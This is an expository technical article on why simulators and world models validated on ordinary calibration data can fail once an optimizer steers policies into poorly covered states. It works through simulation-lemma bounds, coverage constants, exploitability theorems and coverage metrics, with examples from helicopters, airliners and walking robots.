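# Validating a simulator where the optimizer goes

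## Why calibration data and optimized behavior come from different states

A simulator predicts the next state of a system from its present state and an action. For a helicopter, the state consists of position, orientation, velocity and rates of turn, the action is the setting of the controls, and the prediction is the state a fraction of a second later. Engineers write some simulators by hand, as equations of motion. Others are neural networks that learn from recordings of the system, and roboticists usually call these world models. Both kinds stand in for the true dynamics, the way the real system moves from one state to the next.

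People mostly want simulators to help them decide what to do. A policy, such as an autopilot, is a rule for choosing an action in each state. An optimizer is a procedure that searches for the policy or design with the best score in the simulator. The score measures whatever the user wants more of, such as distance walked or closeness to a planned flight path. This search may need thousands of trials, and real trials are expensive. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, point out that experiments on physical robots take time, need experts to run them and wear out costly equipment.

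People normally calibrate and validate a simulator before relying on it. Calibration sets parameters such as masses and friction coefficients so that the simulator's predictions agree with real measurements, called the calibration data. Validation compares its predictions with real measurements not used in calibration. A convenient measure for both is the one-step error, which is the distance between the predicted and true next states for a given state and action. The simulator passes if the average one-step error is small, but that average covers only the states and actions that somebody happened to record.

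A policy's visit distribution, or occupancy, is how often it visits each pair of state and action. The data also have a visit distribution, which comes from whoever or whatever was controlling the system during the recording. *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2012) illustrates the mismatch with a helicopter. Engineers fit a model to samples collected near the desired trajectory, for example while an expert flies it. An optimizer then computes a policy from the model. When that policy controls the helicopter, it flies poorly because it enters regions where there were no samples and the model is inaccurate. This can happen even when the model's error on its training data is small.

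### Why the data stay in ordinary conditions

Airliner simulators are a well-documented case. *Dynamics Modeling and Simulation of Large Transport Airplanes in Upset Conditions*, a NASA and Boeing study by Foster, Cunningham and colleagues, gives two reasons why training simulators were unreliable in upsets, meaning flight far outside the normal range and often past the stall. Certification required very little of simulators outside the normal range, and neither wind-tunnel nor flight tests usually took measurements there.

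The simulators nevertheless produced predictions for those conditions. Their aerodynamic databases were rectangular tables, and the builders extrapolated or estimated the entries they had no measurements for. In one training simulator, they extrapolated the pitching moment from 20 to 30 degrees of angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) and held it constant beyond 30. Foster and colleagues tested scale models in wind tunnels at angles up to 85 degrees and found that the simulator overstated the airplane's pitch stability between 20 and 30 degrees and understated it beyond 30. The wing stalled near 12 degrees, and full nose-up elevator could hold the airplane at about 25, so a pilot could reach the extrapolated part of the table with the ordinary controls.

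One response is to use the simulator only in its validated region, the states and actions where its error has been checked and found acceptable. Guidance from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, cites a simulator standard for recovery from unusual attitudes that covers only tasks that are inside the normal flight envelope and supported by validation data. Simulators for full upset training have had to meet further requirements since March 2019. A human instructor can keep training within the validated region, but an optimizer will not stay there unless somebody builds the limit into the search.

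Logs of normal operation have the same gap for a more benign reason. A chemical plant's controller is meant to keep temperatures near their targets, and if it works, months of logs may contain barely an hour of data with temperatures far from those targets.

Expert demonstrations cover a still narrower range of states, because experts succeed. *ProWorld* (2026), which builds a world model for testing robot policies, notes that successful demonstrations offer few examples of policy mistakes. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) took successful demonstrations of robot manipulation tasks, altered the actions (a grip too weak, a release too early) and executed the altered sequences to find which ones failed. They then used a world model, which they had further trained on the official data for these tasks, to score the failures. In the worst of four groups of tasks,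 the model gave almost 80% of 484 real failures a success-like value. In the others, the share was 64%, 54% and 2.5%, but in the group with the 2.5% share the model also rated 99% of the successes as failures. In all four groups, it distinguished success from failure at about chance level.

On a physical arm, a model trained only on successful demonstrations predicted what looked like success for 27 of 30 failing sequences. These errors seem to come largely from the training data. When Xu and colleagues added executed failures and successes from altered demonstrations, without changing the architecture or training objective, the 80% figure fell to 30%, though false alarms on actions that work rose somewhat.

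Validation on overall outcomes can miss this sort of fault. *WorldFailBench* (2026) compared seven world models with reference environments and found that a model can match how often a policy succeeds without capturing how the policy fails or which conditions turn success into failure.

Collecting data more broadly helps, but it seldom scales. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning; Lessons We've Learned* (2021) reports that optimizing in a learned model works when the data cover a particularly broad range of states and actions. But describing the motion of a rigid body in flight takes twelve numbers, and a grid with ten values for each has a trillion cells, not counting control inputs. Uniform sampling also often requires placing the system in any state at will, which nobody can do with a real helicopter.

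The textbook alternative is to excite the system enough to identify its parameters, then rely on the equations everywhere else. Ross and Bagnell point out that this assumes the true dynamics belong to the model class, the set of simulators that the fitting procedure can choose from. If no simulator in the class matches the true dynamics, the class is misspecified, and parameters that fit one region well may fit another poorly.

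### Why the optimizer leaves them

A new policy has to depart somewhat from the data to improve on the old controller, because a policy that took the same actions would get the same score. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial on learning policies from fixed datasets, separates this shift into two parts. The new policy takes different actions in familiar states, and those actions lead it to different states. Both would happen even if the optimizer did not exploit the simulator's errors.

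An optimizer selects policies with high predicted scores. A policy's predicted score is its real score plus the value gap, which is its score in the simulator minus its score in reality. Because the optimizer has access only to the sum, it picks policies that are good, policies that the simulator overrates, and policies that are both, and it can't distinguish between them.

The effect can arise without any physics. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) studied it in decision analysis, and EA Forum's *Optimizer's curse* reproduces the paper's smallest example. Three alternatives are all truly worth zero. An analyst estimates each with an independent, unbiased, normally distributed error of standard deviation one, and takes the one with the highest estimate. That estimate averages 0.85, so the analyst should expect to be disappointed by that amount. The expected disappointment grows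 as the search covers more such alternatives, reaching about 3.2 with a thousand.

Muratore and colleagues prove the corresponding result for simulators and call it the simulation optimization bias. Suppose the physical parameters are uncertain, and the optimizer works with the average score Ĵ(θ) of policy θ over a handful of simulators with randomly drawn parameters. For any fixed policy this average is an unbiased estimate of the true expected score J(θ). Even so,

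E[ max Ĵ(θ) ] ≥ max J(θ),

where both maxima run over all policies. The reason is short. Whatever simulators come up in the draw, the winning score is at least as high as the score of the truly best policy in those same simulators, and the latter averages out to the right-hand side. So the winner's simulated score is, on average, at least as high as anything a policy can really achieve. The proof supposes that reality is one more draw from the same distribution of parameters. A simulator that leaves out a phenomenon altogether falls outside it, and there is little reason to expect such a simulator to do better.

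Errors that lower a score can persist indefinitely. If the simulator wrongly predicts that a maneuver ends in a crash, the optimizer avoids the maneuver and nobody tries it on the real machine. Errors that raise a score draw the optimizer towards them, and Ross and Bagnell describe how this happens where data is sparse. The model may badly underestimate costs in those regions, and the optimizer then steers the policy towards them.

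In robotics, the review *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021) credits Koos and colleagues with the hypothesis, in 2010, that the fittest solutions in simulation often rely on poorly simulated phenomena. In *Crossing the Reality Gap*, Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013) studied a four-legged robot whose gait depended on only two parameters, so they could examine the whole parameter space. They optimized the gait in simulation ten times. The best gaits from these runs covered an average of 1294 mm in ten seconds in the simulator, but 411 mm on the floor, with a standard deviation of 425 mm on the floor.

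The team then ran 5,500 trials on the real robot and as many in simulation, and mapped the score over the whole parameter space. The simulated map had four main peaks, while the real one seemed to have a single important peak, which overlapped with only one of the four. In one corner of the map, parameters that scored well in simulation scored very badly on the real robot. Mouret and colleagues attributed most of the discrepancy to contact models too crude to reproduce slipping feet, and to unstable gaits in which small inaccuracies grow.

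The simulator was bad only for some gaits. Many gaits covered more than 900 mm both in simulation and in reality, and the best reached about 1500 mm in reality. An engineer who distrusted the contact model might have kept to gaits that avoid slipping, but the optimizer used only the score.

This failure is now called model exploitation, in which an optimizer selects a policy over another because of the simulator's errors, although the selected policy performs worse in reality. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) formally defines a simulator as exploitable if it ranks some two policies in the opposite order from the true dynamics. For systems with finitely many states and actions, the paper proves that exploitability is close to unavoidable. If the optimizer can vary action probabilities freely, even within a small range, then any simulator that distinguishes between policies at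 all either ranks every policy exactly as the true dynamics do or reverses the order of at least one pair.

The theorem shows that reversals exist, but it does not show that an optimizer will find a harmful pair. The paper concedes that small, rare reversals are unlikely to matter for safety, but in the walking robot example an optimizer did find a harmful pair.

### Two regions, worked through

Suppose the calibration data spend 0.1% of their time in a region R, where the one-step error is 0.5, and the rest elsewhere, where it is 0.001. The average error on the data is 0.001 × 0.5 + 0.999 × 0.001, or about 0.0015. Now an optimizer finds a policy that spends 40% of its time in R. That policy meets an average error of 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.001, or about 0.20, some 130 times more. The simulator has not changed between the two calculations; the weights have. (The policy visits R 400 times as often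 as the data do, and the largest such ratio over all states and actions is the coverage constant, a factor in many error bounds.)

More validation data from the same source do little to expose the problem. Of 1,000 independent measurements, one falls in R on average, and there is about a 37% chance that none does. A lower average error on the data is also weak evidence that the simulator is accurate under the policy. If engineers halve the error outside R, the average error on the data drops by a third, but the average under the policy barely changes. If they halve the error inside R, the average on the data drops by only a sixth, but the average under the policy drops by half. A fitting procedure that minimizes average error on the data would therefore favor the first improvement.

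The 40% figure is a simplification, because errors in R make a policy's visit distribution in the simulator differ from its distribution in reality. A policy that stays in R for a long time in simulation may in reality cross it once and end up in a state that appears in neither the data nor the simulated runs.

### Why conservation checks are not enough

Measurements in unusual states are hard to get, but the simulator can also be checked against the laws of physics, for example by testing whether energy appears from nowhere or momentum vanishes. These checks take little effort and catch some faults. Mouret and colleagues mention that simulated robots often leap unrealistically into the air when they hit the ground. If a leap takes more energy than the motors and the fall supplied, adding up the energy will reveal the error.

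A simulator with a wrong parameter can still pass a conservation check, however. Suppose a sled slides across a level floor at 3 meters per second, with a friction coefficient of 0.3 in reality and 0.6 in the simulator. The real sled stops after about 1.5 meters and the simulated one after about 0.76. In both cases friction turns all the kinetic energy into heat and the floor takes up all the momentum, even though the simulated sled stops in the wrong place.

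Muratore and colleagues use an example that illustrates the same point, though for a different purpose. A spring catapult on Mars or Venus throws a mass m to the height h = k(θ − x)²/(2mg). This formula equates the spring's energy with the mass's gravitational potential energy, so it conserves energy for any stiffness k, pre-extension x and gravity g. The correct height depends on the planet, and only a measurement can determine it.

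### The regress

The obvious remedy is to collect data from the states the optimizer reached and refit the model. Ross and Bagnell describe this as common practice among control engineers, who fit a model, compute a controller and test it on the real system. If it performs poorly, they collect data from other states and start again. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that learns to race through a similar loop, using each new policy to collect the data for the next model.

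But refitting the simulator also changes which policy the optimizer chooses. Once the error in R is gone, the policy that exploited it loses its high score, and the next winner may score well because of errors in some other region with little data. If the model class is misspecified, refitting can also make the simulator worse where it used to be accurate. Suppose the real floor is dry in one place and wet in another, but the simulator has a single friction coefficient. Fitting that coefficient to the wet patch makes the simulator wrong on the dry one, where it had already passed validation.

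Validating and refitting a simulator leads to a regress, because the refit changes the optimizer's choice and the new choice needs validating too. Engineers stop when performance is satisfactory or the budget runs out, but neither shows that the simulator would have matched reality in the next round. Does the optimizer's choice eventually stay where someone has already compared the simulator with reality, or can each refit move it somewhere new?

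## What accuracy on the calibration data can guarantee

Validation checks a simulator one step at a time, but users care about the score of a whole run. The simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002, uses the one-step error to bound the difference between a policy's value in the simulator and its value in the real system. The bound is useful if the simulator is accurate in every state, but weaker if it is accurate only on average over some dataset. In that case, the bound for an optimized policy can be too loose to guarantee anything.

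### From one-step error to value gap

Suppose each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, and the simulator gets the rewards right but can be wrong about the next state. A policy's score is the expected sum of its rewards, with the reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. The highest possible score goes to a policy that earns 1 on every step, and it equals 1 + γ + γ² + ... = 1/(1−γ). This number is called the planning horizon, h, and is roughly the number of steps that matter (ten for γ = 0.9, a hundred for γ = 0.99).

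Real systems are partly random, so the lemma compares probabilities. The one-step error at a state and action is now the total variation distance, which is the share of probability that the simulator puts on the wrong next states. If a real robot's foot slips one time in ten and the simulated foot never slips, the error there is 0.1. An error of 1 means that the simulator and the real system have no possible next states in common.

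The proof takes a few lines, and Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, set it out in full. Fix a policy, and let V(s) be the score it really collects from state s onwards and V̂(s) the score it collects in the simulator. The immediate reward is the same in both, so any difference comes from what follows:

V(s) − V̂(s) = γ × [mean of V over real next states − mean of V̂ over simulated next states].

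Adding and subtracting the mean of V over the simulated next states gives

V(s) − V̂(s) = γ × [mean of V over real next states − mean of V over simulated next states] + γ × [mean of V − V̂ over simulated next states].

The bracket that contains only V is the harm from mispredicting this one step. The misprediction moves some probability from the right states to the wrong ones, and no two states differ in V by more than h. If δ is the largest one-step error anywhere, the harm is therefore at most δh. The bracket with V − V̂ is the same gap again, one step later. So if G is the largest gap from any starting state,

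G ≤ γδh + γG, and therefore G ≤ γδh/(1−γ) = δh(h−1).

The bound grows roughly with the square of the horizon h because the simulator can err on each of about h steps, and each error can spoil about h later steps. With δ = 0.001, the bound is 0.09 out of a possible 10 for a horizon of 10, 9.9 out of 100 for a horizon of 100, and 999 out of 1000 for a horizon of 1000. A simulator can thus be excellent for short plans without providing any useful guarantee for long ones.

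Part of that growth is an artifact of the proof. The recursion adds a fresh δ of misplaced probability at every step, even when the running total has passed 100%. Lobel and Parr instead track how much probability the real and simulated runs still share. After one step they share at least 1 − δ, and every further step preserves at least that fraction of the overlap, so after t steps at least (1−δ)ᵗ remains. Summing over the steps gives

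value gap ≤ δh(h−1) / (1 + δ(h−1)).

For δ = 0.001, this hardly changes the bound at a horizon of ten, but at a horizon of a thousand it lowers the bound from 999 to about 500. No tighter bound is possible using only δ and h, because the value gap can equal this one exactly. This happens when a machine earns 1 on every step forever, but in the simulator it breaks down for good with probability δ per step.

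### The errors that count are the ones the policy meets

The largest error anywhere is a crude summary if the policy never goes near it. The derivation above can do better by applying the same split at the next state, and the one after, instead of substituting the maximum. This turns the gap into a sum of single-step harms along the run. Jamieson, in lecture slides for a University of Washington course on the statistics of reinforcement learning, states the lemma in this form, as an exact identity:

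Q − Q̂ = γ (I − γP̂)⁻¹ (P − P̂) V.

Here Q and Q̂ are the real and simulated scores after a given first action, P and P̂ are tables of real and simulated transition probabilities, and I is the identity matrix. P − P̂ contains the one-step errors, and V converts them into lost or gained score. The inverse matrix equals I + γP̂ + γ²P̂² + ..., which adds up the policy's discounted visits in the simulator. Taking absolute values gives

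|value gap of π| ≤ h(h−1) × (average one-step error over π's visits).

The inequality holds with either the policy's simulated visits or its real ones, because we can swap the roles of simulator and reality.

With the version that uses simulated visits, engineers could bound the value gap without running the policy from start to finish on the real system. They can compute where the policy goes in the simulator before it controls any machine. If they could then put the real system into those states and measure the one-step error there, they would have the bound. It holds even if the policy would immediately leave those states on the real system, because the departure would appear as a one-step error in the state where it happened. Setting up the states is difficult, and so is repeating each measurement often enough to estimate probabilities.

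Small one-step errors are sufficient for a small value gap, but they are not necessary. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) gives the example of a television showing static in the background. A simulator that leaves out the static predicts the scene badly but still scores every policy correctly. The paper also describes the opposite case, in which a simulator is 99% accurate on average but wrong about one crucial transition that an optimizer can learn to visit repeatedly.

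Total variation is also a strict measure for continuous states. If real and simulated motion are both deterministic, and the simulator always puts the robot a millimeter from its true position, the one-step error is 1 everywhere and the lemma is useless. Dann and colleagues recommend distances that account for how far apart two states are. A value bound based on such a distance must also assume that nearby states lead to similar scores.

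### A simulator fitted once on fixed data

In practice, engineers know the average error on their data and want to know how good the optimized policy is. Ross and Bagnell analyze the simplest procedure, in which engineers sample states and actions from a fixed visit distribution ν, fit the best simulator in the model class, run the optimizer once and deploy the policy π̂ it returns. They ask how much worse π̂ can be than some other policy π′, such as the one that performs best in reality.

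Write J for real scores and Ĵ for simulated ones. The difference between the two policies splits into three:

J(π′) − J(π̂) = [J(π′) − Ĵ(π′)] + [Ĵ(π′) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)].

The middle bracket compares the two policies inside the simulator. It is at most zero if the optimizer found the simulator's best policy, and otherwise at most the optimizer's shortfall. The other two brackets are the value gaps of π′ and π̂, up to sign. So if the optimizer found the simulator's best policy and no policy has a value gap larger than B, the optimized policy is at most 2B worse in reality than the best policy.

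The lemma bounds each of these gaps by the policy's average error over its own visits, whereas the engineers have measured the average over ν. The coverage constant converts one into the other. For a policy π it is

c(π) = the largest value, over all states and actions, of (how often π visits them) / (how often ν does).

Since π visits nothing more than c(π) times as often as the data do, its average error is at most c(π) times the average error on the data. Putting the pieces together gives Ross and Bagnell's bound:

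J(π̂) ≥ J(π′) − (optimizer's shortfall) − [c(π̂) + c(π′)] × h(h−1) × (average error on the data).

They write the bound in terms of costs and use a distance twice as large as total variation, so their version has an extra factor of one half. They also show that the bound is tight, by constructing examples where it holds with equality.

If c(π′) is large, the data contain little from the states that π′ visits most. Ross and Bagnell regard the dependence on c(π′) as inevitable, because no method can hope to match a policy that operates mostly in states the data don't cover. Engineers can often keep c(π′) small by including expert demonstrations, but they can't control c(π̂) this way, because they collect the data before the optimizer has chosen π̂. To be safe, they have to assume the largest constant of any policy that the optimizer might return.

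That worst case may be infinite. If the data come from an existing controller that never enters certain states, a new policy that enters them has no finite constant, and it may perform arbitrarily worse than the controller it replaces. Sampling all states and actions equally often makes the worst case finite. With N state-action combinations, each makes up 1/N of the data, and no policy can give any of them a share above 1, so the constant is at most N. For the earlier grid over the motion of a rigid body, N is at least a trillion, so the average error on the data would have to be well below a trillionth for this worst-case bound to be informative.

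Collecting more data from the same source does not change the constant, which depends on where the data lie and not on how many there are. More data do reduce the average error by shrinking the sampling error, typically in proportion to 1/√m for m measurements. The rest of the average error is the error of the best simulator in the model class. If the class contains the true dynamics, that error is zero and enough data will eventually offset any finite constant, though offsetting a constant of 400 at the 1/√m rate takes 160,000 times as many measurements. If the class is misspecified, the coverage constants still multiply an error that no amount of data removes.

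Even the average error on the data is hard to observe, because each measurement yields one next state, while total variation compares whole distributions. Ross and Bagnell therefore also give the bound in terms of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which maximum-likelihood fitting minimizes. If this divergence averages 0.005 over the data, the average total variation is at most 0.05. But as Dann and colleagues point out, the loss engineers see on validation data, the negative log-likelihood, is the divergence plus the randomness of the real system. Unless the engineers know how random the system is, they cannot tell how much of the loss comes from the simulator's error.

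### The two regions again

In the earlier example, the optimized policy spends 40% of its time in region R, which contains 0.1% of the data, so its coverage constant is 400. The bound on its average error is 400 × 0.0015, or about 0.60, while its true average error is about 0.20.

The overstatement comes entirely from outside R. Inside R, the data contribute 0.0005 to the average error, and multiplying by 400 gives 0.2, which is correct. Outside R, they contribute 0.001, which becomes 0.4, although the policy spends less time there than the data do. A single constant has to apply the worst ratio to every error, because we can't tell from an average over the data how much of the error came from R.

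The errors look worse when converted to bounds on the gap in score. At a horizon of ten, h(h−1) is 90 and the highest possible score is 10. For a policy that goes where the data went, the lemma bounds the value gap by 90 × 0.0015, or about 0.13. For the optimized policy, even the true average error of 0.20 gives a bound of 18, which exceeds the highest possible score. Lobel and Parr's version, with the worst error δ = 0.5, gives a bound of 8.2. The real gap may be much smaller, since errors in R may cancel or have little effect on the score, but we can't establish that from the one-step errors alone.

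This assumes that the engineers know the 40% figure. Before the optimizer runs, they have to allow for a policy that spends all its time in R, whose coverage constant is 1,000. The bound on that policy's average error is 1.5, but total variation never exceeds 1, so validation that was adequate for the old controller provides no guarantee about the new policy's error.

### Wrong scores and wrong rankings

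However, an optimizer can find the best policy without correct scores. If a simulator overrates every policy by exactly 10%, its best policy is still the best in reality. An inaccurate simulator might usually rank policies correctly even where the bounds on its scores are too loose to be useful.

The theorem in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (May 2026) undermines this hope. In the present notation, a simulator and the true dynamics form an exploitable pair if the optimizer can choose between two policies π and π′ such that

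J(π) > J(π′) and Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π).

Dynamics are trivial if they give every available policy the same score, and two dynamics are equivalent if they rank all the policies in the same order, ties included. Every pair of non-trivial, non-equivalent dynamics is exploitable if the set of policies contains an open set, meaning that the optimizer can change at least one policy's action probabilities slightly in every direction without leaving the set.

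The theorem rules out rankings that differ only in their ties, with the simulator giving equal scores to policies that are unequal in reality. This makes it stronger than the tautology that different rankings must differ somewhere.

In the proof, a policy's action probabilities are coordinates on a map, and its score is the height of the land at that point. The simulator and reality each have their own landscape over the same map. Suppose that at some point the simulated land rises fastest to the east and the real land rises fastest to the north. A short walk southeast then goes uphill in the simulator and downhill in reality, so the policies at its two ends are a reversed pair. Such a direction exists whenever the two directions of steepest ascent differ, including when they are opposite.

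The only exception is when both scores have the same direction of steepest ascent everywhere in the open set. Here the proof uses the fact that, with finitely many states and actions, each score is a ratio of two polynomials in the action probabilities, so its behavior in a small region determines its behavior everywhere. The shared direction therefore extends to all policies, the two scores always rise and fall together, and the dynamics are equivalent.

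Restricting the search to good policies does not avoid the problem. The set of policies within a fixed margin of the optimum contains an open set, however small the margin, and so does the set of nearly deterministic policies, so the theorem still applies. It does not apply to a finite shortlist, such as ten candidate gaits, because a finite shortlist contains no open set, and a simulator may well rank those ten correctly. The paper found no general condition that guarantees a safe but imperfect simulator for a finite set, and leaves the question open.

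If no candidate on a shortlist has a value gap larger than B, the simulator correctly orders any two candidates whose simulated scores differ by more than 2B. Using this test requires a bound on the value gaps of those particular candidates.

### How large a reversal can be

A reversal may be too small to matter. If the directions of steepest ascent in the simulator and in reality differ by one degree, a walk that climbs in the simulator as fast as it descends in reality does both at less than 1% of the steepest rate. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* introduces a tolerance ε to separate serious reversals from negligible ones. A pair of dynamics is ε-exploitable if the two dynamics rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, each by a margin of more than ε.

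The lemma then shows when this cannot happen. Suppose that π beats π′ by more than ε in reality, and π′ beats π by more than ε in the simulator. The value gaps of the two policies then have to account for a total disagreement of more than 2ε, so at least one of them exceeds ε. If Lobel and Parr's bound on the value gap is no larger than ε, there can be no such pair. Setting their bound equal to ε and solving for the horizon gives what the paper calls the safe horizon:

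H(ε, δ) = [ (1+ε) + √( (1−ε)² + 4ε/δ ) ] / 2.

For any planning horizon up to H(ε, δ), the simulator has no reversals larger than ε for any set of policies. As before, δ is the largest one-step error over all states and actions.

With a tolerance of ε = 0.1 and a worst one-step error of 0.001, the square root is √(0.81 + 400), or about 20.02, and the safe horizon is (1.1 + 20.02)/2, or about 10.6 steps. If a single region has an error of 0.5, the square root falls to √(0.81 + 0.8), or about 1.27, and the safe horizon falls to about 1.2 steps. That corresponds to a discount factor below 0.16, so the second step counts for less than a sixth as much as the first, which leaves almost no room for planning.

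Long horizons require small errors even without a bad region. When the safe horizon is many steps long, it grows roughly as √(ε/δ), so planning twice as far ahead requires errors about four times smaller. For a robot that chooses an action fifty times a second, planning two seconds ahead takes a hundred steps, which at the same tolerance of 0.1 requires a worst error of about 0.00001.

The formula is tight, meaning that some simulators have reversals this large as soon as the horizon exceeds H. The paper's example has a state that gives 1 point per step and a trap that gives none. In reality, one action is safe and the other leads to the trap with probability δ, but the simulator has the two actions swapped, so the optimizer always picks the risky one. With δ = 0.001 and a horizon of 100 steps, it loses about 9 points out of 100, although the simulator is 99.9% accurate at every step.

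Most simulators are not wrong in such a harmful way. The paper also computes the largest reversal in some three-state systems with a horizon of ten and a policy with one adjustable probability. In one system, the worst one-step error is 0.81 and the formula allows reversals of up to 8.79, but the largest actual reversal is 0.66. In another, the worst error is smaller, at 0.64, but the largest reversal is 4.35. The size of the reversal evidently depends on which transitions the simulator gets wrong, as well as on how large the errors are.

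The relaxed definition has its own weakness, because it counts a reversal only if the margin is large in both the simulator and reality. Suppose the simulator ranks π′ above π by 0.05, while in reality π′ is worse by 5. With a tolerance of 0.1 this pair does not count, yet the optimizer will choose π′ over π and lose 5 points. In an extreme example from the paper, the simulator gives every policy the same score, so there are no reversals, but an optimizer that used it might return the worst policy. The safe horizon offers better protection than the definition does. Within it, every value gap is at most ε, so the simulator's best policy is at most 2ε worse in reality than the true best policy.

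### Why ordinary data cannot certify the worst error

Both calculations of the safe horizon could describe the simulator in the two-region example. Its error outside R is 0.001, and engineers who generalized from that would calculate a safe horizon of 10.6 steps, when the actual figure is 1.2. Ordinary measurements seldom fall in R, and a single observed transition gives little information about a probability distribution. The average error on the data, 0.0015, also looks much more like the harmless case.

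The reason is that δ is a maximum over all states and actions, while a dataset yields averages over the states and actions it covers. In a region with no measurements, the error can be as high as 1 without affecting any validation figure. Even for one state and action, engineers would have to repeat the action from that state about 3,000 times without seeing a particular outcome that the simulator leaves out to be 95% confident that its real probability is no more than 0.001.

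Theorists often avoid this problem by assuming that they can sample the real system from any state. The algorithm in Jamieson's slides tries every action in every state N times, tabulates the results and plans with the table. This controls the maximum error directly and is feasible for a small system that can be reset to any state. For a helicopter, the guarantee depends on an assumption about the unmeasured states, for instance that the dynamics change only gradually from one state to the next.

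The exploitability theorem does not cover continuous systems, which include most physical machines. The paper leaves those to future work. Also, even if a reversed pair exists, an optimizer may never encounter a harmful one, because it compares only a tiny fraction of all pairs.

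## Measuring whether validation data cover the states a policy visits

The average error on the calibration data does not show how accurate the simulator is in states that the data miss. Engineers therefore try to measure coverage by comparing the states a policy visits with the states where the simulator has been tested. The measures use different criteria for whether an untested state is safe, and they can give conflicting results for the same state.

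### The validation domain and the application domain

Engineers distinguish the validation domain, the range of conditions their tests span, from the application domain, the range where they intend to use the simulator. In *Simulation Predictions Within the Validation Domain* (2023), a conversation published by the engineering simulation association NAFEMS, Gregory Westwater asks whether tests at room temperature, 400°F and 800°F validate a simulator for everything in between. William Oberkampf replies that tests assess accuracy only at the tested points, and that "validated" in this sense does not mean good or adequate. So the validation domain extends beyond the conditions where the simulator is known to be accurate. It includes the untested conditions between tests, and it can include tested points where the simulator did badly.

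A simulator's accuracy varies within the domain because its approximations hold better in some conditions than in others. A formula for small deflections of a beam becomes less accurate as the beam bends further, and a model of smooth airflow fails once the flow becomes turbulent. Oberkampf suggests fitting a surface to the errors at the tested points to estimate the error between them. This works if the error changes gradually. Hills and Dowding (2005), in *Statistical Validation of Engineering and Scientific Models*, warn that interpolation is risky when data are sparse, because a high-order polynomial can pass through every point and oscillate between them.

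Validation gives less assurance outside the tested range. Romero, in *On Model Validation and Extrapolation for Best-Estimate-Plus-Uncertainty Predictions*, criticizes the usual practice of accepting a simulator if its error against experiments meets some requirement. The requirement applies to the test conditions, but the user needs accuracy in the application. To translate one into the other, engineers would need a single model that changes smoothly from the test setup into the application as its parameters vary, and Romero found that simulators of the time could not do this. He concludes that nobody can guarantee accurate extrapolation, although well-chosen experiments can improve the odds.

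For an optimized policy, the application domain is the policy's visit distribution, so it changes with every new policy.

### Hulls and distances

Suppose engineers test a drone simulator at different forward speeds and climb rates, each on a scale from 0 to 1. They fly the real drone at the four corners of this square, (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and the simulator predicts all four flights perfectly. An optimizer then returns a policy that flies at half the maximum forward speed and climb rate, (0.5, 0.5).

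The convex hull of the tests is the smallest region without dents that contains all of them, like the area inside a rubber band stretched around pins. A state lies in the hull if it is a weighted average of tested states, with weights that are not negative and add up to one. Egeberg (2014), in *Optimal Design of Validation Experiments for Calibration and Validation*, describes a coverage measure that Hemez and colleagues based on it:

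coverage = (volume of the hull) / (volume of the application domain).

For the drone, the hull is the whole square, so coverage is 100% and the policy flies in the middle of it.

This measure is weak because only the outermost tests affect it. Egeberg applied it to a simulator of an aluminum alloy, for which an algorithm added tests at various temperatures and deformation rates in ten batches. Coverage did not change between the fifth and ninth batches because every new test fell inside the existing hull. The measure also requires more tests than there are dimensions, and with many dimensions the hull fills so little of the domain that nearly every state counts as extrapolation. When Egeberg spread 100 tests over an eight-dimensional domain, the hull filled 2.5% of it, and in ten dimensions it filled 0.3%.

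Nearest-neighbor distance takes the interior into account. For a state x and tested states x₁, x₂, ..., it is

d(x) = the smallest of the distances from x to x₁, x₂, ...

The drone policy's state is well inside the hull of the tested states, but it is 0.71 from the nearest one, farther than any other state in the square. The two measures also disagree about a state at (1.05, 1), which is slightly faster than any test. It lies outside the hull but only 0.05 from a tested state.

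Which measure is more useful depends on the drone. If the drone's behavior changes steadily with speed and climb rate, its behavior at the four corners determines its behavior in the middle. But if its frame vibrates strongly only at medium speeds, and the simulator leaves this out, the simulator can match all four tests and still be badly wrong at (0.5, 0.5).

Distances also need a common scale for quantities with different units. In the version Egeberg describes, engineers scale each variable by how strongly it affects the simulator's output. This keeps irrelevant variables from dominating the distance, but it relies on the simulator being tested. If the simulator wrongly ignores air temperature, temperature adds nothing to the distance, and tests at one temperature seem to cover all of them.

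Adding dimensions to the state space tends to leave states farther from the nearest validation test. A rigid body's motion is described by twelve numbers, so testing every combination of their minimum and maximum values would take 4,096 tests. With each number's range scaled to length 1, the center of the space would still be 1.73 from every test.

### Adding a penalty for extrapolation

*Defining Coverage of a Domain Using a Modified Nearest-Neighbor Metric* (Egeberg, Atamturktur and Hemez, 2013) calls for a coverage measure that rises with each test at a new setting, favors spread-out tests over clustered ones, treats extrapolation as worse than interpolation, and does not depend on expert opinion. An earlier measure required an expert to decide how large a region each test covered. In an aluminum example, regions spanning 45% of each axis gave full coverage after six batches, while regions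 spanning 25% gave only 80% after ten.

The combined measure places a fine grid of g points over the application domain and averages

D = (1/g) × sum over grid points of [distance to the nearest test + distance to the hull],

where the distance to the hull is zero for points inside it. Coverage is then 1/D − 1/D_max, where D_max is the value of D for a single test in a corner. It starts at zero and has no upper limit.

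For the four drone tests, D is 0.38 and D_max is 1.53, so coverage is about 1.96. A fifth test at the center reduces D to 0.27 and raises coverage to about 3.04, while the hull ratio stays at 100%. The state at (1.05, 1) has a penalized distance of 0.10, which is twice its plain distance but far below the center's 0.71.

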